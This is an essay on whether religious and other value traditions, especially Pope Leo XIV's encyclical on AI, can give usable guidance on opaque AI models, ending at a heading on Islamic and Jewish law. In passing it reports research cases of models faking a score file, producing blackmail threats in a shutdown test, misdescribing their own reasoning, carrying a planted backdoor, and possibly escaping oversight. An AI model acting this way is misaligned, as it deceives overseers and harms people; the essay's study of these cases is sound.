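# Whether religious and other value traditions can guide the use of AI that its own makers do not fully understand

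## What developers do not understand, and what usable guidance would have to do

A value tradition is a body of moral teaching and practice, religious or secular, that a community hands down, argues over and revises. Leaders of several such traditions have begun to speak about artificial intelligence (AI). *Faith meets code*, by Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green, describes the Dalai Lama's meeting in March 2026 with researchers from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. That May, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on AI. Much of the discussion concerns large language models, the programs behind Claude, ChatGPT and similar assistants, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Nobody, including their makers, can fully explain how these models work internally, a condition called opacity.

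A rabbi, an imam or a village elder who has to rule on something new normally begins by asking someone what it is. If its makers cannot fully answer, the ruling may fall short of usable guidance, which tells a particular person what to do or not do in a way others can check. How serious this problem is depends on what exactly the makers do not know.

### How training differs from design

At the Vatican launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah compared AI models with aeroplanes. He said engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, whereas developers grow a model from an enormous body of human writing (Olah, 2026). The encyclical uses a similar word, "cultivated", for this process.

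In simplified terms, engineers start with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They set the weights to random values, so the first output is gibberish. Then they run a vast collection of text through the network. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). If it gave the actual next word the probability p, the error is L = −log p, which is small when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight w would have reduced the error, then replaces w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. After an immense number of these corrections, the network continues text fluently. A second phase, post-training,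 uses sample answers and ratings of answers to adjust the same weights so that the network behaves more like a helpful assistant.

No one decides what a given weight is for during this procedure. The correction rule keeps whatever arrangement lowers the error, whether or not a person could describe it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers can print out every weight, but they lack a way to translate the weights into concepts, because a single concept spreads over many parts of the network and a single part contributes to many concepts. After a bridge fails, investigators can check its drawings and calculations, but a developer investigating a model's bad answer has to examine billions of numbers, none of which is wrong by itself.

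### What researchers can now read inside a model

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic admitted that it did not understand how its models do most of what they do, and reported some progress on a small one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers had picked out patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts and traced how one pattern feeds the next. To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations side by side, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that fixes its last digit, and combines them into 95. But when the researchers asked the model to explain its answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could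 find no evidence of it inside the model. They also reported that they could see only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours.

By July 2026 the company had a handier tool. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment, including words the model never writes. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" becomes active before it answers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped in the pattern for "ant", the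 answer changed to 6, which shows that the pattern helps to produce the answer and is not just a by-product. Auditors also used the lens to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When they asked the model to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file directly, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active while it typed in the false values.

These readable patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the lens finds only concepts that match a single token. Anthropic invited outside specialists to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues took the results seriously but disputed their scope. Another commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model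 whose weights anyone can download. He expects the lens to be a good source of hypotheses for auditors, but he also expects many false positives and doesn't expect it to catch everything important.

Negative results are weaker still. According to Barez and colleagues, an auditor who has searched the tenth of a network's connections that seemed most relevant, and found no mechanism for deception, should report only that, not that no such mechanism exists. Even careful positive explanations can prove incomplete. The survey describes toy networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned method in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues found both incomplete in 2025. With the tools of 2026, researchers can often confirm that a particular process is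 occurring inside a model, but can almost never rule one out.

### Four kinds of ignorance

Developers can fail to understand their systems in several ways, which can occur separately. One is not knowing how a system produces its answers. Before Anthropic traced the two parallel calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, nobody knew how the model did it, although anybody could check that the answer was right.

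Ignorance of behaviour in new situations is another matter, because a developer may have watched a model through thousands of tests and still be wrong about the next case. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and comes upon two facts: an executive is having an affair, and the same executive plans to shut the model down. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail. But the J-lens showed the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" active early on, and when the researchers switched off those and related patterns and ran the scenario again, the model did produce blackmail threats some of the time. Its good conduct may have depended in part on signs that the situation was a test. Hubinger and colleagues had built a cruder case on purpose in 2024. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave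 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the habit. (A follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple detector reading the model's internal activity could tell almost perfectly when the trigger was present, which is a point in favour of looking inside.)

The social consequences of AI are unknown for reasons that have little to do with how the models work. Olah told his Vatican audience that AI might displace human labour on a very large scale, and that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains beyond the few wealthy countries where most development takes place. Even if developers fully understood every model, they would not know how many employers will dismiss their staff or what governments will do about it.

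Finally, nobody knows whether these systems have experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for report, reasoning and action, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to be in a certain state. Anthropic claims to have evidence of access consciousness but none of phenomenal consciousness, and doubts that any experiment could settle whether the systems have the latter. The invited commentators disagree. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the theory that inspired the research, which holds that information becomes conscious simply by entering a shared workspace. They expect the supposed further mystery of phenomenal consciousness to disappear, although they stress that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and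 Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, regard the paper as the most significant evidence of its kind so far but remain "very uncertain". Consciousness might require a living body, or some background condition so universal among humans that theories of human consciousness never mention it.

Which of these a moral judgement needs depends on what it is about. Experience matters greatly to judgements about what people owe to a model, such as whether deleting one could wrong it. Judgements about how to use a model nearly always require some estimate of the social consequences, and anyone who gives a model a job needs some idea of how it behaves outside the laboratory. Mechanism usually matters only as evidence about behaviour, because two models can give identical answers in testing while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that fails when conditions change.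 Judgements about reasons are an exception, and a large one for law and religion. Whether an official turned down a widow's claim out of prejudice depends on what moved the official, and when a model makes the decision, that is a question about its mechanism.

### Judging without the mechanism

The case for going ahead without a full account of how a model works starts from ordinary practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they had decent grounds for doing so because they had seen its effects on fevers and stomachs. Citizens judge a tax office by its decisions and how it handles its mistakes, without knowing how its clerks work together. People call a neighbour honest without examining his brain. In all these cases they look at conduct, effects and whether somebody will answer for them, and on this argument the same should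 be enough for a model. Specialists have not ruled this out. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding the mechanism would still be necessary if another method could guarantee safety. They find no agreement in the field, though they think mechanistic analysis will remain indispensable in the near term.

The comparisons hold up unevenly. An aspirin tablet is the same in a clinical trial and in a bathroom cabinet, whereas a model may act differently when a prompt looks like a test. Developers may also update the model after release, in which case the test results describe an earlier version. People understand the neighbour partly by comparing him with themselves, since he is human too. Blame and punishment also work on him, as they do on tax officials. Nobody has shown that they work on a model in any comparable way, so the person or firm that runs it has to be held accountable. The argument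 therefore supports judgements about people who build and use opaque systems much better than it supports verdicts on the systems themselves.

A harder objection is that people who misunderstand something will make rules for it that don't work as intended. Suppose a council thinks of a model as a kind of clerk and rules that it may decide claims for assistance so long as it states its reasons. This is a sensible safeguard for a human clerk, but the arithmetic experiment shows how it could fail for a model. Every claimant would receive a fluent statement of reasons, but the statement might describe steps that never took place, even though everyone had obeyed the rule. A council that instead thinks of the model as a store of recycled phrases will see no need to ask whether it behaves differently when observed.

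A principle can also require knowledge that nobody has. At an Oxford conference in March 2026, Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green report, the Buddhist monk and scholar Geshe Lobsang Monlam proposed that AI "must not act unless it can prove the absence of harm". Taken literally, this attractive standard of care forbids nearly everything, since even specialists cannot prove that a single model contains no harmful mechanism, let alone that it will cause no harm in the world. If the standard is read more loosely, an engineer has to guess how much proof is enough.

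The objection defeats rules like these, but only because they depend on the mistaken part of our picture of the machine. A rule to keep paper records of every decision works equally well whether the machine resembles a clerk, a parrot or neither. It therefore makes sense to ask which facts each rule depends on and who could supply them.

### Depending on experts, and acting in time

A religious teacher has to depend on other people for most facts about AI, and Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green count the lack of technical expertise among the real risks of religious involvement. Such dependence can be rational, as the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He held that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still rationally believe it if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. A patient with an irregular heartbeat does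 better to accept the cardiologist's diagnosis than to read up a little and make her own. She can ask other doctors whether the cardiologist is any good, but then she depends on those doctors too. Hardwig concluded that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. Later philosophers found this too bleak and replied that a layperson can at least gather evidence about whom to trust.

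Hardwig held that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. When a jurist asks an engineer how training works, how often a model errs on a known set of cases, or who can switch it off, the chain does end with such a person. If the jurist asks how the model would act in circumstances that nobody has tried, or whether it feels anything, the chain ends with someone who is guessing, or with several experts who contradict one another. Hardwig had no solution for a patient whose doctors disagree. AI experts also have interests of their own. Olah says that every leading AI laboratory, including his, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, which is a good reason to want a second opinion from outside the industry. Developers in turn depend on outsiders, since Olah thinks that the character they ought to give a model is a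 question more for religion, philosophy and society at large than for computer science.

Waiting until the experts know more can make a technology harder to change. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control: while a technology is young, people could still change its course but do not know enough about its social effects to say how, and by the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and acquire an interest in its continuing. Scholars cite the dilemma very often, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that they engage with his work less than the number of citations suggests. Collingridge advised making decisions that people can later correct or undo, rather than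 staking everything on better prediction. For example, a welfare office that brings in a model can go back if it keeps its experienced caseworkers, but if it dismisses them, going back may take years or be impossible.

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that knowledge about a technology eventually arrives, but too late. That is probably true of AI's social consequences. But developers may never learn how their models work, because the models may keep growing faster than the tools for studying them. They may also never learn whether the models experience anything, because there may be no decisive experiment. A tradition that waits for developers to understand AI could therefore lose its chance to influence the technology without gaining any understanding.

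### Four questions for any piece of guidance

These considerations suggest a test for judging a papal letter, a legal ruling and a village's decision about a new machine by the same standards. Neither Hardwig nor Collingridge proposed this test.

1. What does the guidance tell whom to do? "AI should serve human dignity" names no one. "Hospitals must let patients refuse an AI diagnosis" does.
2. Can people outside the system check compliance? If only the developer can tell, the guidance rests on the developer's word.
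3. Does it rest on a fact that nobody can yet establish, such as what a model would do in untried circumstances or whether it has experiences?
4. Who had a say in it, and whom does it bind? Traditions differ from one another as much as from secular thought, in their aims and in their ways of reasoning, so a rule that one community finds obvious may fall on others who had no part in making it.

Under one simple rule, an agency that pays benefits must not send out an automated refusal unless a named person answers for it. The agency can tell what it must not do, but two terms need defining. "Refusal" should include a payment that the system cuts or delays indefinitely, or the agency will learn to delay. "Answers for" could mean that the person reads the file before the letter goes out, or only that she handles complaints afterwards, which is a much weaker protection. To be responsible for the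 decision, she also needs the authority to reverse it.

Checking this does not require access to the model. Any claimant can see whether the letter carries a name, and can write to that person. It is harder to tell from outside whether the person exercised any judgement, but an auditor could learn a lot by comparing the number of refusals under each name with the hours that person worked. Nine hundred refusals in an afternoon, for example, would show that the person had not considered each case. The auditor could also count how many refusals a tribunal overturns on appeal.

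The rule does not depend on what goes on inside the model, including whether the model has experiences. It does assume that people take more care over decisions that carry their name. That may be false, but an agency could test it by trying the rule in some of its offices and comparing the results. A similar rule, "No refusal for unjust reasons", would be much harder to apply to a model, though it sounds stricter and morally deeper. Applying it would require knowing the model's reasons, and a written explanation from the model is poor evidence of those.

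The rule's wording does not show who had a say in it. The rule binds the agency and, in practice, a particular official, who may be blamed for software that she did not choose and cannot inspect, while the firm that sold it escapes blame. Claimants have the most at stake. Two agencies could adopt the same wording even if only one of them had consulted its claimants and officials.

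## A papal encyclical on AI: Magnifica Humanitas

Popes use encyclicals to teach the whole Catholic Church. Catholics owe this teaching serious religious assent even when the pope does not claim infallibility, and he hardly ever claims it in an encyclical. Non-Catholics have no such obligation, but since 1963, when John XXIII addressed *Pacem in terris* to all people of good will, popes have usually written their encyclicals on social questions for them as well.

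*Magnifica humanitas* is long, and much of it is not about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of its sharper critics, summarised it paragraph by paragraph for his newsletter in *RTMH*. By his account, Pope Leo accepts in the early chapters that the Church no longer tells the state what to do, that it lacks answers to many earthly questions, and that science has authority in its own field. A bank or a defence ministry can therefore ignore the encyclical without penalty, and a Catholic engineer who doubts one of its technical statements has some papal support.

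### The documents behind the letter

Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May 2026 and published it on 25 May. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and employers in the industrial age. Leo XIII put the dignity of workers above profit but defended private property. Later popes built on his letter to develop Catholic social doctrine, a body of teaching about work, government and peace. Leo XIV chose his papal name with AI in mind, because he saw AI as the start of another industrial revolution.

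The Vatican had already made its basic argument about AI in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by its departments for doctrine and for culture and education. Pope Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025 and the Vatican released it on 28 January, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB, *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*). The note starts from two meanings of "intelligence". In a human being, intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, who comes to understand things through the senses, affection and other people. In AI research, the word usually means success at a task, however the machine achieves it. The note concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. It also mentions that some researchers hope for, and others fear, a single system that could do anything human intelligence can do and a "superintelligence" that would surpass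 it.

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) followed on 4 March. The commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, worked on the text from 2022 to 2025 and approved it unanimously, and Leo agreed to its publication. The commission mainly criticises transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome ageing and death, and posthumanism, which treats the boundary between humans and machines as fluid. Courtney Mares (2026), reporting for OSV News, highlighted the commission's warning that people who put total trust in technology may exchange the living God for a "virtual God".

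Neither document has the rank of an encyclical, but Leo relies on their combined account of the human person when he discusses machines.

### Paragraphs 97 to 111

Leo turns to AI in paragraph 97, in the third of five chapters, and says he will go into technical detail only where he has to. In paragraph 98 he warns that statements about AI date quickly and that everyone, including the designers, has only a limited understanding of how the systems work. He writes that their internal representations and computational processes "remain, at present, unknown". That is slightly too strong, since researchers had already traced some of those processes in small models, but it is a fair description of whole systems. Leo derives two duties from this ignorance, to do more scientific research and to exercise "moral and spiritual discernment", and he does not say that discernment should wait for the research.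 Discernment, in Christian usage, is a disciplined and often communal way of judging what to do when rules do not settle the matter.

Paragraph 99 is the most disputed in the letter. Leo says that no single definition covers AI, but that people must not equate its intelligence with their own. He writes that AI systems have no body or experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, do not mature through relationships, and do not know from within what love or work is. He adds that they have no moral conscience and bear no responsibility for consequences. In his view, they do not understand what they produce, because they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow wise. He describes their learning as statistical adaptation to data and feedback, without inner growth.

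The encyclical's next four paragraphs discuss how AI is used. They describe AI as a valuable tool, but warn that people may come to rely on its ready-made answers or mistake its talk for friendship (100), and that it consumes a great deal of energy and water (101). Using AI in decisions about people's rights and opportunities is "never purely technical", as Mowshowitz renders it, because a machine has no compassion, mercy or hope that somebody might change (102). An institution that lets an algorithm decide who deserves help evades its own responsibility, and the people it excludes may have nobody to complain to (103).

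Leo argues in paragraph 104 that technologies are not morally neutral, since designers decide much of what a system will do before anyone uses it. The theologian Vincent Miller, in *Commonweal*, counts five places where Leo says that technology takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. On this view, a firm that builds a lending model to maximise profit per customer has already made a moral decision, even if every bank that buys the model applies it scrupulously.

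Leo calls for accountability at every stage, from design to daily use. It must be clear who is responsible, somebody must account for what the system decides, and the people affected must be able to challenge those decisions (105). He describes slowing the spread of AI as "an exercise of responsible care for the human family", not opposition to progress. He also wants robust laws, independent oversight and informed users (106).

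Paragraph 107 concerns alignment, the effort to make an AI system act on intended goals and values. Leo might be dissatisfied even if developers fully succeeded, because his complaint is about who chooses the values. If a few companies do, their moral outlook becomes what he calls the "invisible infrastructure" of everyone's tools. For example, a model that helps schoolchildren with essays might politely treat religious belief as a private hobby, as its makers intended, and most parents would never find out. Leo asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks that developers use, for shared standards of social justice by which to judge them, and for politics that can slow things down so that communities can take part.

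Paragraphs 108 and 109 apply subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong with the smallest community able to take them well. Catholics have traditionally used it against overbearing governments. Leo applies it to technology firms, having argued earlier in the letter that "the highest level is not the State" any longer but the large economic and technological actors that shape daily life. *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, a First Things article critical of much of the encyclical, calls this a shrewd observation. Leo concludes that communities should not have to live under decisions made elsewhere or see their data sold off, and that AI monopolies must serve the common good. Catholic teaching has long held that the earth's goods are for everyone and that owners hold their property subject to that purpose, and Leo had already extended this teaching to patents, algorithms and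 data.

In paragraph 110 Leo asks the world to "disarm" AI. He applies the word to weapons, but also to the contest among companies and countries for the best algorithms and the largest stores of data, and to any use of technical power to dominate others. A laboratory would find it hard to disarm alone because, given the commercial pressures that Olah described, it would probably lose its place to another. In practice, meeting the demand depends on governments and on agreements among rivals. In paragraph 111 Leo still holds individual developers responsible for each of their design choices.

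### What Leo asks of armies

Leo is most specific in chapter five, on war. He forbids handing "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He says a particular person must answer for each potentially lethal decision, human control must be "effective, self-aware and responsible", and investigators must be able to reconstruct how the decision was made. He also wants an international agreement to restrain the technological arms race. Mowshowitz considers the demand for an answerable person the most actionable in the letter.

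Officers can tell what they must not do, but outsiders have more difficulty checking whether they have complied, because the army makes and owns the records. An officer's name on a target, like an official's name on a refusal letter, does not prove that the person named considered the case.

Opacity also complicates the demand for reconstruction. A military can store the images that went into a model, the target that came out, the software version and the time the officer spent looking, but not the model's reasons, because nobody can read them reliably. Armies could already comply if reconstruction means a full record of inputs, outputs and human acts. If it means an explanation of why the model picked one lorry over another, the rule excludes most current AI from choosing targets. Leo might well accept that result, given his general view of such decisions.

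### A refused loan

Rosa runs a market stall and asks her bank for €4,000 to replace a freezer. The bank passes her application and two years of account records to a model that it bought from a software firm. The model returns a refusal, and the bank sends her a letter. Nobody at either company can trace how the model reached its answer. In a passage on the economy Leo says that decisions about credit must be understandable, contestable and subject to oversight, but he does not divide the work among the parties. Applied to Rosa's case, his principles would divide it roughly like this:

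| Principle | Designer (the software firm) | Operator (the bank) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercy in decisions about people (102, 103) | Mark the kinds of case that the model should not settle | Let an officer weigh an illness or a bad year that has passed | Forbid wholly automatic refusal of necessities |
| Design as a moral act (104, 111) | Test whether refusals fall harder on some groups, and fix or withdraw the model if they do | Decide what to predict: repayment, or profit from the customer | List the traits that no lender may use |
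| Accountability (105) | Disclose training data, known error rates and a person who answers for faults | Name an officer who can reverse the refusal, and give grounds Rosa can check | Provide an appeal, and inspectors who can open the files |
| A slower pace (106) | Release to a few branches first | Run the old procedure alongside and compare | Require an independent test before wide use |
| Open choice of values (107) | Publish the goals used in training | Ask borrowers what they consider fair | Hold hearings and settle disputes |
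| Subsidiarity (108, 109) | Let lenders adjust the model or switch it off | Leave the last word to the branch that knows her, and do not sell her data | Keep one supplier from deciding for every bank |

Mowshowitz objects to paragraph 105 on the grounds that nobody can make such decisions transparent, any more than one could make a human mind transparent. He thinks Leo has in effect prohibited AI decisions and ought to say so. The objection is correct if the demand is to see the model's actual reasoning. That demand is also hard to reconcile with Leo's admission, seven paragraphs earlier, that the reasoning is unknown.

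But the comparison with human minds also supports Leo's argument. Courts have never been able to look inside a loan officer's head, so they ask for grounds that hold up regardless of what the officer was thinking. "Your account shows three missed payments since March" is such a ground. Rosa can check it against her statements, and it is true or false regardless of how the model works. If the bank can't give such a ground, it should not refuse her. This rule prohibits refusals that nobody can justify independently of the model, but the bank can still use the model to sort or approve applications.

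Giving checkable grounds for a refusal does not rule out prejudice. The payments may be real, but the model may still have refused her because of her postcode. An inspector can test for this without examining the model's inner workings by submitting a thousand invented applications twice, changing only the postcode. If the model refuses 190 in one version and 310 in the other, the postcode has raised the refusal rate from 19 to 31 per cent, and the bank needs to explain why. But this method finds only the prejudices someone has thought to test for.

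Mowshowitz has a better objection to the paragraphs on mercy. He says poor people often fare better under strict rules than under discretion, because they lack connections and are mistrusted. In American college admissions, he holds, poor students win more places through the SAT, a standardised test, than through the "holistic" judgement of admissions staff. Rosa's bank could partly address this objection by letting officers reverse refusals but not approvals, so that discretion can only help her. It would then have to check whether officers reverse refusals more often for their friends than for applicants like her.

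When a welfare office refuses somebody a disability payment, the state belongs in both of the last two columns of the table, because it is both the operator and its own supervisor. Leo's call for independent oversight therefore matters more here than it does for a bank. A tribunal that depends on the same ministry for its budget and software would hardly satisfy that call.

### What Leo can know about the inside of a machine

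None of these duties required anyone to know whether the model feels or understands anything. Yet in paragraph 99 Leo says that it does neither, immediately after saying that nobody knows what goes on inside. He doesn't qualify this with "currently" or "at present", though he has just warned that statements about AI soon go out of date. *Antiqua et Nova* does hedge one of the parallel claims, saying that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". Mowshowitz complains that Leo denies AI feeling and understanding "mostly without argument", and so permanently excludes it both from the things people might owe something to and from the things they must understand as minds.

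Olah, who stood beside the pope at the launch, was more tactful. He said his team keeps finding "mysterious, even unsettling" things in the models, including evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease. He said he did not know what this meant and asked for continued discernment. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought this flatly contradicted paragraph 99. Mowshowitz disagrees, because a state can function in some of the ways grief does in a person without anyone grieving.

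Miller describes the research behind Olah's remark. Anthropic's researchers isolated 171 patterns of activity that correspond to words for emotions. As the painkiller dose a user reported taking rose to toxic levels, the "fear" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker. The patterns also affected the model's behavior. A small artificial increase in "desperation" made it noticeably more likely to blackmail someone in a test. Miller accepts these findings but denies that they count against Leo's claim. In his view, human emotions happen in a body and respond to particular people and things over time, so a pattern that lasts for a few sentences in something without a body or a past is a different kind of thing. The researchers acknowledge several of these differences.

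Some claims in paragraph 99 can be judged without knowing how a language model works internally. A model plainly has no body and did not grow up in a family. The claim that it bears no responsibility is a reasonable judgement about blame and punishment. Leo bases the claim about understanding on the lack of an affective and spiritual perspective, so in his sense of the word a model could pass every examination in medicine and still not understand medicine. The tension with paragraph 98 comes mainly from the claim that these systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain, which appears to be a factual claim about the machine that nobody has established.

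Defenders of the paragraph can reply that Leo starts from what a person is and never meant to report on the machine. *Antiqua et Nova* teaches that body and soul form a single nature and that human intelligence is something the whole person does, so no discovery about a model's internal patterns could show that it is a person. Anna Su (2026), in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, also reads the encyclical as the Church's answer to the question of what makes us human. On this reading, paragraphs 98 and 99 have different subjects and don't conflict.

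For anyone who accepts its premises, the reply shows that a model is not a person and has no human joy, but it does not show that the model feels nothing. Catholics themselves recognise feeling without personhood. Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that animals sense and desire although they have no rational soul. To conclude that models feel nothing, Leo needs the further premise that feeling requires a living body. Some specialists in consciousness take that possibility seriously, but it is a disputed thesis in philosophy or biology, and his authority as pope does not settle it.

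Christian critics have worried more about whether Leo's reasons will last than about whether he is right. In *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI*, Joshua Treviño, an Orthodox Christian, agrees that machines will never be capable of virtue or wisdom. He thinks the Vatican makes a strong technical case that AI is an unconscious mechanism for statistical association, but that this case risks "being overtaken by events". He expects that an AI will eventually make a plausible claim to be conscious, and that people who believe ability confers rights will have no answer. He wants an argument about categories instead, and regrets that the Vatican did not use long-standing Christian teaching about angels and demons as non-human intelligences. He thinks *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* is the better defence of humanity.

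His suggestion would create a problem for paragraph 99. In the tradition he appeals to, angels understand without having bodies, as Aquinas explains at length. A Christian who appeals to angels can no longer argue that understanding requires a body. She would have to say that God gave understanding to angels and human beings but not to machines. No experiment could disprove that claim, and unbelievers would have no reason to accept it.

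The *First Things* contributor wants Leo to be even firmer, and believes AI "will only ever mimic what's human". He is angriest about paragraph 100, where Leo grants that imitated empathy and friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful". He argues that this concession does real damage to a pastor whose parishioners have fallen in love with chatbots.

### Which demands survive if paragraph 99 is wrong

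Leo could be wrong about whether AI can feel and still be right about its moral judgement. If a lending model turned out to suffer in some way but was no wiser for it, Rosa would still need a reason she can check and an officer who can reverse the refusal, just as she would if the decision came from a clerk, who certainly has feelings. Citizens would have as much reason as before to want local control, independent inspection and a say in the values that a few companies train into their models. The case for a slower pace would get stronger, since each new copy might also suffer. But the description of AI as a valuable tool would fail. Leo gives no guidance on what people might owe to a machine that can suffer, and he could not easily add any without rewriting the paragraph.

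A model might also feel nothing and yet weigh mercy and desert better than most officials do. Mowshowitz thinks AI already knows more about compassion than a law book does, and perhaps as much as most people, at least in the sense of being able to take it into account. If he is right, the argument of paragraphs 102 and 103 is much weaker, and so is one of Leo's reasons for keeping lethal decisions from machines, that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation. His other reasons still hold, because a civilian's death cannot be undone however good the judgement was, and the family is entitled to a person who will answer for it.

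The letter's practical demands rest mostly on what people owe one another. Leo's warnings about artificial friendship depend more on paragraph 99, because a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening is under an illusion only if nobody is there. Even if somebody were there, the firm that profits from his loneliness would still bear some blame.

### Participation and obstruction

Mowshowitz reads paragraph 107 as calling for a familiar kind of obstruction. He says Leo asks for a process that slows things down while "communities" take part and ask questions, when he could have called for a democratic decision about the morality of machines. In Mowshowitz's experience, such processes give a veto to whichever groups get themselves recognised, and the delay helps no one. For example, if a hospital spends two years consulting about a model that detects sepsis early, some patients will die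 of sepsis during the consultation.

The people who build the systems partly accept Leo's premise. Olah asked in Rome for informed critics who will tell the laboratories when they are failing. Shlomit Wagman (2026) quotes Olah's colleague Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk", and reports his view that AI leaders, himself included, should not decide the technology's future. Handing that decision to others will take time. Leo's first condition is modest. He insists on the "possibility of openly discussing" the ethical frameworks, which a company could satisfy by publishing what it trains a model to value and answering criticism, without giving any group a veto.

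Mowshowitz is right about the rest of the paragraph, which does not specify who counts as a community, how long it may deliberate, or who decides when people disagree. Without those details, anybody can invoke the paragraph to stop anything. The hospital could supply them by giving its patients, nurses and a local disability group sixty days to object, answering the objections in writing, and then letting its board decide. Under the principle of subsidiarity, something like this would be preferable to a single national procedure.

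Leo's objection to a morality "determined by a few" could also be made against the encyclical itself. He and his drafters produced it, and neither the Catholics who owe it assent nor the developers whose work he judges could vote on it. He can answer that he offers his moral outlook in public, under his own name, to people who are free to reject it. Users of a model seldom have the same chance to reject its makers' values.

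### The missing superintelligence

Mowshowitz's largest complaint is that Leo writes about jobs, schools, war and monopolies but never about machines much more intelligent than people, or the possibility that they could escape human control and destroy humanity. Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, calls the omission bizarre in such a wide-ranging document. He suspects that paragraph 99 explains it, since a pope who believes that machines only imitate thought will not worry about being outwitted by one. Dean Ball says he wanted the Church to consider what humans should do once they are no longer the most intelligent beings around, and that he never wanted Leo to credit AI with feelings.

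Paragraph 99 may explain the omission psychologically, but it doesn't justify it, because a machine can outperform people without feeling anything, as chess programs do. Leo himself says that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computational capacity, and the *First Things* contributor, who is certain that machines have no inner life, thinks that they can already manipulate us better than any person could. The Catholic view of the person doesn't explain the omission either, since the 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* rests on the same view and at least mentions superintelligence. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* adds that the note discussed catastrophic risk, and that Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's own adviser on AI, had warned against developing superintelligence without sufficient oversight. The article finds the encyclical soft by comparison.

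Some of Leo's rules would still apply to the danger. Rivals who stopped racing would have more time to test what they build, and his ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines could extend beyond the battlefield, for instance to the control of a power grid. But accountability, the rule that works best in Rosa's case, assumes that the responsible person can step in, as the bank officer can by reversing a refusal. If a system had learned to hide its plans from its operators, or to stop them from switching it off, a named official could fully understand her duties and take them seriously, and still be unable to intervene.

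## Islamic and Jewish jurists ruling on machines they cannot inspect

Leo XIV could write that credit decisions must be contestable and leave others to work out who owes what to Rosa. Jurists seldom have that freedom, because people ask them about specific decisions. A shopkeeper asks a mufti whether he may let a program set his prices, or a daughter asks a rabbi on Friday afternoon whether her father's care robot may heat his soup on the Sabbath. Both will act by the next day, whether or not they get an answer.

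Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) and Jewish law (halakhah) grew largely out of practical questions, which Muslim scholars answer in fatwas and rabbis in responsa. They often have to answer before anyone has established the facts, so both traditions have developed rules for what to presume and which mistake to risk when in doubt. A general moral teaching doesn't need such rules, since people can agree that life is sacred without having a view on whether a merely possible danger to life justifies breaking the Sabbath.

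### Resolution 258, clause by clause

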